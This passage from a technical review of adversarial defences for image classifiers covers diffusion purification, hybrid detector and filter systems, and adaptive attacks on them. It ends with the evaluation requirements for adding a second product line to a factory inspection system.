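AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 17 points compared with PGD using the same kind of gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) likewise attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion filters to unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness. Weaknesses can also go undetected for reasons other than randomness. DISCO, a learned filter that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% robustness to 0.00% when Lee and Kim attacked through it directly.

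Lee and Kim also tested a popular remedy for lost detail, which steers the reverse process towards the incoming image. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes two such methods as responses to the trade-off in diffusion time. Lee and Kim tested one of them, which steers by structural similarity, a measure that compares local patterns. It raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%, because the incoming image contains both the detail and the attack. When the attack used a gradient that ignores the filter, robust accuracy appeared to fall by only about one point, so a factory that used steering to preserve cracks in its images could easily miss the larger drop.

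### Where the dispute stands

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on DiffPure through all its denoising steps, which saved memory by recomputing intermediate results during the gradient calculation. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.83%, and doubling either the PGD steps or the random draws did not lower it noticeably. The paper compares this with 71.29% from the original DiffPure paper and 51.13% from Lee and Kim, both for the larger WideResNet-70-16. The drop from 51.13% to 45.83% is less certain than the drop from 71.29% to 51.13%, because the table mixes results for two classifiers and a sample of 512 images has a standard error of about two points.

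At about 46%, DiffPure scores close to the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues, although DiffPure's clean accuracy is a few points higher. Lee and Kim's improved filter, which cleans each image eight times with varying amounts of noise, reached 55.82%, ten points below the best adversarially trained network of the same design in their comparison. On ImageNet, their filter reached 42.15% robust accuracy, against 39.11% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020. But the attack on the ImageNet filters took only 20 steps instead of 200, so their scores may still be too high.

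The case for DiffPure is stronger on attacks that the defence was not trained against. In the original tests, the accuracy of a network trained against L∞ attacks fell to 4.8% under the pixel-shifting attack StAdv, while DiffPure's was 55.0%. The adjoint method probably inflated DiffPure's figure. However, Li and colleagues used a stronger evaluation and also found that their own filter, ADBM, did much better than adversarial training on unfamiliar attacks.

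ADBM fine-tunes the diffusion model to turn a noisy attacked image back into the clean original. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's. However, training the filter requires generating attacks, which DiffPure was meant to avoid.

By 2025, the overestimate was widely accepted. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that found the gains inflated, and describes these filters as particularly difficult to test because they are random and their full gradients take a lot of computation. Researchers still propose new ones, such as *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise. It is unclear how much robustness the newer filters add under attacks as strong as those Li and colleagues used on DiffPure. RobustBench can't be used to find out, because its rules exclude defences with random steps.

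### Seconds per image

On one V100 graphics processor, DiffPure took 10.56 seconds to clean and classify a CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$, while the classifier alone took 0.055 seconds. For an ImageNet image at $t^*=0.15$, the times were 17.14 and 0.062 seconds. At the ImageNet speed, a production line that photographs one part per second would need 18 such processors, and each result would arrive about 17 seconds after the photograph. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is unsuitable for real-time tasks.

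Wong and colleagues needed 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. DiffPure can clean about 390 images in that time, so filtering soon takes longer in total than training, although the two groups used different processors. Lee and Kim's filter is even slower because it takes 470 denoising steps on CIFAR-10 and repeats the whole process ten times. At DiffPure's speed, that would take more than eight minutes per image if the runs were done one after another.

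Most of this time may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues varied the number of reverse steps and compared DDPM, the random procedure used in DiffPure, with DDIM, which adds no noise during those steps. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Reverse steps | Clean, DDPM | Clean, DDIM | Robust, DDPM | Robust, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.49 | 93.50 | 45.83 | 41.21 |
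| 10 | 84.77 | 92.18 | 41.02 | 41.02 |
| 5 | 68.75 | 92.38 | 31.25 | 42.16 |
| 1 | 17.58 | 91.80 | not given | 41.41 |

Robust accuracy is about four points lower with a single DDIM step than with the full DDPM procedure. By Nie and colleagues' timings, the single step would take about 0.16 seconds per image including classification, so one processor could keep up with one part per second. The remaining risk is that it blurs fine detail, because a one-step estimate tends towards an average of the images that could have produced the noisy one. The blur hardly affects the classification of small photographs, but it could erase a crack in a part.

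### A new classifier for the same images

DiffPure is trained without a classifier, so it can be used with a new one without further training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *General Adversarial Defense Against Black-box Attacks*, tested this kind of reuse with a filter that does learn from a particular model. Their filter is a generator network that rewrites the image in a single pass. It trains on pairs of clean and attacked images, with two main aims. The rewritten attacked image should match the rewritten clean image pixel by pixel, and the attacked images of each class should produce features in the protected model that cluster around the same centre as those of the clean images.

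The group trained one generator with PSPNet, a segmentation network, and then used it unchanged to protect another, DeepLabv3. They also trained a generator with a WideResNet classifier and used it to protect a ResNet-50. The classification scores are accuracies, and the segmentation scores are mean intersection over union, which is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. BIM is an iterative attack much like PGD.

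| Images and attack | No filter | Filter trained with this model | Filter trained with the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, segmentation, BIM | 3.8 | 60.3 | 59.0 |
| VOC2012, segmentation, BIM | 11.8 | 65.2 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10, classification, PGD | 8.2 | 84.0 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100, classification, PGD | 17.3 | 57.7 | 42.0 |

Moving the filter from PSPNet to DeepLabv3 lowered performance only slightly on street scenes. Moving it between classifiers lowered accuracy by 11 to 16 points under PGD, but by no more than 3 points under DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The feature-level aim helped protect the second model as well as the first. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy under PGD with the full method, but only 44.5% with a generator trained on the pixel-level aim alone.

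These figures overstate how well the filter would resist an informed attacker. Xu and colleagues made the attack images on a different, undefended network, as someone without access to the protected model might. In the reuse tests, the generator had trained with that same network, so the filter faced a familiar source of attacks. In a harder test that kept the original model, the attacker trained an imitation of the filter and attacked through it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.4% to 74.5%, and the score on Cityscapes fell from 59.5 to 53.6. The attacker still had no access to the real filter, and DISCO's fall to zero shows how much that access can matter.

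### A new kind of image for the same filter

A filter is harder to carry over to a new image domain because its generative model has learned what normal images look like in the old one. A diffusion model trained on web photographs may treat the grain of a steel surface as noise, or turn a group of cells into something more common in photographs. The classifier would then make mistakes on images that nobody had attacked.

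The main experiments on these filters don't test whether a filter trained on one image domain works on another. Nie and colleagues used a separate diffusion model for each of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ (a collection of faces), and Xu and colleagues trained their generators for each dataset. When Lee and Kim moved to SVHN (house numbers), they trained a new diffusion model. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* mentions an analysis of DiffPure on slides of metastatic tissue and extensions to three-dimensional data and sound. For the extensions, researchers replaced the image model with one designed for the new kind of data. Most of this work reuses the method but trains a new model each time.

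A filter that protects a classifier on one dataset may protect it less well on another. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Lee and Kim measured 97.85% clean and 34.30% robust accuracy for DiffPure, so about 35% of its correct answers survived the attack, compared with 52% on CIFAR-10. The right amount of noise also varied by dataset. In the last two rounds of their own filter, they added 125 steps of noise to CIFAR-10 images, 200 to ImageNet images and 80 to SVHN images. They point out that diffusion models are trained without attacked images, so the usual training data offer no proper way to choose such settings.

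Da, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Defense Method Based on Latent Representation Guidance*, designed a filter for satellite and aerial scenes. They chose an autoencoder, partly because they considered diffusion too slow for real-time work, and trained it only on clean images of such scenes. To clean a new image, the filter rebuilds it from a compact code, compares the result with a conventionally denoised copy, adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, and repeats. Training needs no labels, attacks or classifier, so the filter can work with any classifier of these scenes.

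The same design limits the filter to one domain. Da and colleagues rely on the autoencoder giving clean and attacked images different codes, and the adjustment is meant to correct that difference. An unattacked image of a tissue slide or a machined part would also get an unusual code, and the filter might wrongly adjust it towards an aerial scene. A factory or hospital could retrain the filter on its own clean images, which are easier to collect than examples of every defect or disease.

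The satellite filter reportedly has better robust accuracy than other leading defences, but its autoencoder is a reason for caution. When Nie and colleagues used the same type, NVAE, as a simple filter for faces, clean accuracy was 99.43% but robust accuracy was 0.00% at 16/255. The satellite filter's repeated adjustment may make it stronger, or it may only make the gradient harder to follow, as with DiffPure.

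Before running any attack, an engineer can pass clean target images with known cracks or lesions through the frozen filter at several noise levels and check whether the classifier still finds them. If the classifier no longer finds them, the filter has failed the most basic test and needs no further testing. Otherwise, it still needs to be tested against an adaptive attack on the target images. Colour needs a separate check because Nie and colleagues warn that diffusion models are sensitive to it and that DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions.

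## Defences that combine several methods

An engineer can put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier and add a detector that holds back suspicious images. The argument for combining them is that different kinds of methods fail on different attacks, so together they should fail less often than any one of them.

Feature squeezing, one of the filters in the Philips study, combines two methods in its original form. Rounding brightness levels removes small changes to many pixels, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removes large changes to a few pixels. An attacker has to make one kind of change or the other, so the pair seems to cover every attack.

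### Three combined defences under an adaptive attack

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this reasoning on three combined defences. The first, a detector based on feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, the rounded one and the smoothed one, and compares the three lists of label probabilities. Its score is the largest total difference between any two lists. For example, if one list gives two labels 90% and 10% and another gives them 70% and 30%, the total difference is 0.4. On MNIST, the method's inventors set the detector to flag images that scored above 0.3076.

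The second defence was an ensemble of one general classifier and many specialists, each of which covers only some of the labels. When they disagree, the system's confidence falls, which marks the image as suspicious. The third defence combined three detectors designed by separate groups. One is a network trained to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, another does the same using the classifier's inner layers, and the last measures how unusual the classifier's final features are. An image is flagged if any of the three detects an attack.

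These defences had looked strong against static attacks. Feature squeezing's inventors reported that their detector correctly classified 99.74% of a test set that was half clean and half attacked images.

He and colleagues instead attacked each system as a whole. Against feature squeezing, their optimiser followed the gradients for the original and smoothed images together. Rounding gives no useful gradient, so they left it out of the search but kept only those images that also passed the complete check. Against the three detectors, they merged everything into a single classifier $G$ with one extra label, "attacked":

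$$G(x)_{N+1}=\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_i F(x)_i,\qquad D(x)=\max_j D_j(x)$$

Here $F(x)_i$ is the original classifier's score for the $i$-th of $N$ labels, and $D_j(x)$ is positive when detector $j$ raises an alarm. A single alarm gives the extra label the highest score. The attacker therefore only has to find an image to which $G$ gives a wrong ordinary label, and standard attacks on classifiers can do that.

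The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations they found, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Combined defence | Images | No defence | Rounding alone | Smoothing alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.29 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | – | 0.18 |

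The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded for every image. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.601 corresponds to a typical change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255, so a very small change was enough to defeat feature squeezing. The search against rounding alone must have missed smaller perturbations, because it found larger ones than the search against the combination, and any image that fools all three versions also fools the rounded one.

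The MNIST result is less damaging. A perturbation of 4.76 is a typical change of about 43 levels per pixel. He and colleagues call this very small, but it would probably be visible on a black-and-white digit. They also started with only 100 images per sample, then removed those the classifier already got wrong. None of their combinations included an adversarially trained classifier, so they showed that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one, but did not test how much a weak defence would add to a strong one.

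### Why failure rates can't be multiplied

The argument for hybrids needs a condition that is easy to overlook: no single perturbation within the budget may defeat every part. Let $A_j(x)$ be the set of permitted perturbations of image $x$ that defeat part $j$. A hybrid whose parts must all fail before the attack succeeds is safe on that image only if

$$A_1(x)\cap A_2(x)\cap\dots\cap A_n(x)=\varnothing$$

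A combined defence can fail even when its parts have different weaknesses. Each part may stop many attacks that the others miss, but a single perturbation may still get past all of them, and an adaptive attacker searches for that perturbation.

To look for such overlap among the three detectors, He et al. made images to fool one detector at a time and counted how many also fooled the others. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the lowest and highest share that could have fooled all three.

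| Images made against | Fool the image detector (%) | Fool the inner-layer detector (%) | Fool the feature detector (%) | Fool all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100 | 43 | 96 | 39–43 |
| Inner-layer detector | 51 | 100 | 92 | 43–51 |
| Feature detector | 21 | 18 | 100 | 0–18 |

An attacker who knew only about the inner-layer detector would therefore have beaten all three with at least 43% of the images.

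Suppose that each detector misses 10% of attacked images in separate tests. Multiplying the rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one image in 1,000. But this is correct only if a miss by one detector says nothing about the others. The general rule is

$$P(\text{all miss})=P(1)\cdot P(2\mid 1)\cdot P(3\mid 1,2)$$

where the bar means "given that". If the inner-layer detector misses 100 images out of 1,000, and 43% to 51% of those also fool the other two, then 43 to 51 images get past the whole system. The simple product was too low by a factor of more than 40. Even the corrected figure describes an attacker who ignores two of the detectors, and one who targets all three can do better.

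*ATHENA* (2020) addresses this problem by training many classifiers, each on images altered by a different transformation, and combining their answers, for example by majority vote. It argues that two or three transformations can't cover every attack but a large, varied set can. More variety may well reduce the number of images that fool every classifier. However, an attacker doesn't have to fool them all, because a majority vote fails once more than half agree on the same wrong label. Testing whether more classifiers help therefore requires an attack on the vote itself.

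### A traffic-sign classifier with three defences

Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, built a hybrid for one image domain. They used photographs of 18 kinds of American road sign, taken from cars in San Diego. The system works as follows:

1. A classifier, Inception-V3, labels the sign while a separate text reader looks for words such as "STOP". If the words match a known sign, the system uses the label they indicate.
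2. If the reader finds no match, the system cuts eight random crops from the image for Inception-V3 and ten for a second classifier, ResNet-152, and enlarges each crop to full size.
3. The 18 answers go to a vote, and the most common label wins.

The paper is inconsistent about what happens when the text reader and Inception-V3 disagree about a sign. In one passage the defence goes by the text, and in another it sends the image to the vote.

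The next table gives percentage accuracy on 1,451 test images. MIM is an iterative attack much like PGD, except that each step keeps some of the previous step's direction. FGSM, MIM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1, about 25 levels out of 255.

| Attack | Inception-V3 alone | JPEG filter | Black-and-white filter | Random crops only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 88 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
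| FGSM | 75 | 76 | 66 | 84 | 89 |
| MIM | 10 | 23 | 56 | 53 | 87 |
| PGD | 8 | 24 | 57 | 58 | 87 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 13 | 87 | 67 | 89 | 89 |

The hybrid's results look excellent, but nobody attacked the whole system. Khan and colleagues made every adversarial image by attacking Inception-V3 alone, without the crops, the second classifier (ResNet-152) or the text reader. ResNet-152 and the text reader therefore faced only perturbations designed for another network. Khan and colleagues call the setting white-box, but by their own definition a white-box attacker also knows the defence.

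Doubling the budget to 0.2 barely lowered the hybrid's accuracy, while the other methods' accuracy fell close to zero under MIM and PGD. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign of resilience, but it may equally mean that the attack had little effect on two of the hybrid's parts. Machado and colleagues recommend raising the budget to check the attack itself, because a larger budget should normally make it succeed more often.

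The comparison with random crops suggests that the other parts add 34 points under MIM, 29 under PGD, 5 under FGSM and nothing under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Khan and colleagues never removed only the second classifier or only the text reader, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. They attribute most of the gain on signs with words to the text reader. Under PGD, the hybrid recognised 97% of stop signs but only 64% of roundabout signs, most of which have no text. However, it also recognised only 73% of the signs for a speed limit of 65 and mistook some of them for 55. About half of the images that it labelled "pedestrian crossing" showed something else.

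An adaptive attack would combine the losses of both classifiers, average them over many random crops and add a term that misleads the text reader. Khan and colleagues argue that perturbations spread over the whole image tend to leave the words readable, but an attacker who knows about the text reader can concentrate the perturbation on the words.

### A three-module proposal and a circuit-board inspector

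Machado and colleagues proposed a more general hybrid in their 2020 survey. It has three modules, each of which picks a method at random from its own set for every image. The first module detects attacked images, the second filters the images that the first has flagged, and the third classifies them with a robust model. They knew of no earlier work with this design and suggested it as a direction for research, without building it or testing it against attacks.

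The filter processes only the images that the detector flags, so an attacker who fools the detector then has to fool only the final classifier.

Random choice also protects less than it seems to. With three methods in each store, there are 27 possible combinations. An attacked image that defeats nine of them succeeds one time in three, but an attacker who can submit it five times has an 87% chance of at least one success. As in attacks on other randomised defences, an adaptive attacker can also average the gradient over the combinations to find an image that defeats more of them.

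Ghosh, Roy and colleagues, in *SHIELD-PCB* (2024), built a hybrid defence for factory images that classifies 20 kinds of component on printed circuit boards. They trained a small network alternately on clean images and on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. They placed an isolation forest, a standard tool for finding unusual data, in front of the network. The forest was trained on the network's features for clean images and discards anything that looks abnormal.

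Ghosh and colleagues report high accuracy for most components, but only on the test images that passed the filter. Rejecting every difficult image would improve this score, so it means little without the share of clean and attacked images that the filter rejected. Their attacks took a single step, and they designed none of them to get past the filter. Like the Philips discriminator, the system may have learned to handle only one attack algorithm. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks can still fool it. They also expect difficulties with other board designs, whose components, orientations and manufacturing variations may differ from those the filter has learned.

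### Combining purification with a robust classifier

The hybrids above depend on several weak parts. Another approach starts with adversarial training and adds a part that covers what it misses. *NADD* describes purification as such a complement. *Keep It Real* (2025) argues that purification should work whether or not the classifier itself is robust, so in principle one could add it to an adversarially trained classifier.

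That independence needs testing, because MeanSparse and the neural ODE block also seemed to help adversarially trained networks until stronger attacks showed otherwise. Those components sit inside the network and a purifier sits in front of it, but a purifier's apparent benefit could disappear in the same way.

Adversarial training can also improve the purifier, as ADBM showed on CIFAR-10. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) fine-tunes a purifier together with one classifier, a WideResNet-28-10, and then uses the purifier unchanged with a WideResNet-70-16 and a ResNet-50. It reports the highest robust accuracy in its comparison for both new classifiers, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 1. This supports reusing a purifier with a new classifier, but it isn't evidence that the purifier would work on a new kind of image.

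On ImageNet, the best version of *AMRM-Pure* has a robust accuracy of 36.87%, higher than that of the other purifiers it was compared with. The adversarially trained MIMIR Swin-L has 59.68% on RobustBench. The tests differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it gives no reason to replace a robust classifier with a purifier.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) adapts the classifier to the purifier instead. The classifier trains on both the original images and purified copies, so it learns to handle the changes the purifier makes to clean images. The threat model is usefully strict in one respect, because the attacker knows the random number generator's seeds and can reproduce the purifier's output exactly. But the classifier now depends on that purifier, so a factory that changed the purifier would have to retrain the classifier and would lose the main convenience of a separate filter.

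### Mixing a robust and an accurate classifier

A different kind of hybrid aims to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Bai (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combines the label probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one, both already trained. In its simplest form, the mixture is

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

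where α is the weight of the robust network. This hybrid doesn't need its parts to fail on different attacks. Suppose the attacker controls the ordinary network completely and makes it give a wrong label a probability of 1. The mixture is still correct if the robust network's lead $m$ for the correct label over every other label is large enough:

$$\alpha m>1-\alpha$$

With α = 0.75, the robust network's lead has to exceed one third. If the robust network gives "scratched" 70% and "good" 20%, the mixture gives them 52.5% and 40%, so the attack fails. If the robust network gives them 50% and 30%, the mixture gives them 37.5% and 47.5%, so it classifies the scratched part as good. Bai proves that if the robust network has a certificate, no attack within a calculable radius can make the mixture misclassify the image.

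On clean images, the ordinary network can correct the robust one. Suppose the robust network gives 50% to "good" and 40% to the correct label, "scratched", while the ordinary network gives "scratched" 98%. The mixture then gives "scratched" 54.5% and classifies the image correctly. Mixing therefore works best when the robust network is more confident in its correct answers than in its mistakes, and Bai attributes most of the improvement to this difference in confidence.

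*MixedNUTS* (2024) strengthens the pattern without further training. It transforms the robust network's scores before mixing, and chooses the transformation that gives the highest clean accuracy while keeping a required level of robust accuracy. Attacking the mixture again for every candidate transformation would take too long, so the method relies on assumptions about which images matter. The finished mixture still needs to be tested with its own attack.

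The ordinary network contributes little or nothing under attack, so the mixture's robustness has to come from the robust network. But robust models are often much less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images, as Bunzel's comparison showed, and mixing can recover some of that lost accuracy. A factory that mixes two classifiers has to run both on every image and check the robust network's confidence on images of its own parts.

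### When a borrowed defence makes the system worse

Adding a defence can do harm even without an adaptive attacker. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) studied two defences against printed patches, LGS and ILP. Both look for areas with unusually sharp edges, where a patch is likely to be. LGS darkens those areas, and ILP fills them in from their surroundings. LGS comes from image classification, where adaptive attacks had already broken it. Other researchers had since used both defences in systems that estimate optical flow, the movement of each pixel between two video frames.

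Scheurer and colleagues applied the defences to the inputs of seven optical-flow networks and tested them on street scenes. The table gives the results with LGS for three of the networks as average distances in pixels, so lower is better. The first two numeric columns give the error on clean frames, and the other three show how much a patch changes the estimated motion elsewhere in the frame.

| Network | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, LGS | Patch, no defence | Ordinary patch, LGS | Adaptive patch, LGS |
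|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 |

The defences helped only one of the seven networks, FlowNetC, which is old and fragile. They more than doubled the error of RAFT and GMA on clean images and made both more sensitive to patches.

The filter itself caused this. It flags many ordinary edges in a street scene as suspicious and damages them. Its threshold is relative to the sharpest edges in the image, so when a patch has very sharp edges, the filter acts on the patch and leaves the rest of the scene intact. This changes the estimated motion across the frame. The estimate improves in some places, but the robustness score counts any change, so it exaggerates the harm. Still, a plain checkerboard that Scheurer and colleagues designed by hand changed RAFT's output by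 1.45 pixels with LGS and by only 0.19 without it, so an attacker could disturb the defended system without knowing anything about the network.

This is a change of task rather than image domain, but the same problem could occur between image domains in a factory. A filter that detects sharp edges might work on images of smooth metal but damage every image of a printed label.

### Requirements for adding a second product line

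Suppose a plant inspects metal housings with a detector, a mild filter and an adversarially trained classifier, and now wants to inspect glossy plastic caps as well, at one per second and 20,000 a day. The faintest scratch that matters on a housing differs from the metal by 40 brightness levels, while the faintest flow line on a cap differs from the plastic by 10.

The caps need their own threat model. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can close a gap of 16 levels, which leaves the scratch visible but can erase the flow line. Adversarial training at that budget would train the classifier to label flow lines in images that no longer contain any. The budget for caps has to be below 5/255, and even then the line may become too faint to recognise. The plant should also write down who could alter the images, at what point, and whether the worst outcome is shipping a faulty cap or stopping the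 production line. Machado and colleagues want such a statement to be precise enough for an outside tester to attack the system under the same conditions.

Every threshold has to be set again on clean images of caps, as the feature-squeezing experiment shows. He and colleagues had a threshold for MNIST but none for CIFAR-10, where clean images had an average score of 0.225 and successful attacks only 0.168. A new threshold would not have helped much on CIFAR-10, because the attacked images scored as more normal than the clean ones. The filter also has to be checked on clean images of caps. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that diffusion purifiers lower a classifier's accuracy on images that differ only slightly from the training data, even without an adaptive attacker, and that some other kinds of purifier preserve accuracy better. The plant should therefore measure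 how many flow lines the classifier still finds after filtering.

The limit on false alarms should apply to the whole system. Three detectors that each flag 1% of clean caps could together flag up to 3%, or 600 caps a day to inspect by hand. If the plant can handle only 200, it should set the combined false-alarm rate at 1%. A test on 2,000 clean images would then produce about 20 alarms, too few to narrow the true rate beyond roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. The report on the system should also state how many attacked images the detector stopped, a figure *SHIELD-PCB* omits. An attacker who wants to halt the line might set off alarms on purpose, so the test should include attacks on sound caps.

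The main security test is an adaptive attack on the detector, filter and classifier together, using images of caps. He and colleagues showed how to merge the parts into one target. The tester should also try images made against each part separately, since images made against the base network revealed that the neural ODE block was vulnerable after a direct attack had failed. Machado and colleagues add some simple checks. A white-box attack should do better than a black-box one, and a random search should not find successful perturbations that the main attack missed. If either check fails, the tester should fix the attack before trusting the result.

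To find out whether each part is worth keeping, the plant should remove one part at a time and design new attacks against the remaining system. Reusing the old attack images could bias the result either way, because the tester designed them for the full system. On the traffic signs, adding the second classifier and the text reader to random crops gave no improvement under one of the four attacks, and in the optical-flow tests the whole defence did harm. With 1,000 test images, a difference of one or two points may be chance. If the plant trained two parts together, as in *PurSAMERE*, it also has to retrain the part that stays.

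The last requirement is enough computing time for training and use. The plant may have to repeat the slow adversarial training whenever the product or the camera changes. In use, the running times of all the parts add up. For a sign without readable text, the traffic-sign hybrid runs its classifiers 19 times, once at the start and 18 times for the vote. At 50 milliseconds per run on a small computer beside the line, that would take 950 milliseconds and leave almost no time for the text reader before the next cap arrived. DiffPure would take far too long at any setting with a hundred steps. Khan and colleagues argue that their hybrid is fast enough for a car because the car's processor has a higher rated speed than their own, but they give no measured time per image. The plant should time the complete system on the computer it will use.

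Some of the work done for the first line carries over. The plant can keep the code for the attacks, the test procedure and a rule that rejects transparent pixels. It can start the new classifier from the old weights and fine-tune it with attacks on images of caps. But if it uses one network for both products, it also has to repeat the tests on housings, because training on caps changes the weights that protected the first line.
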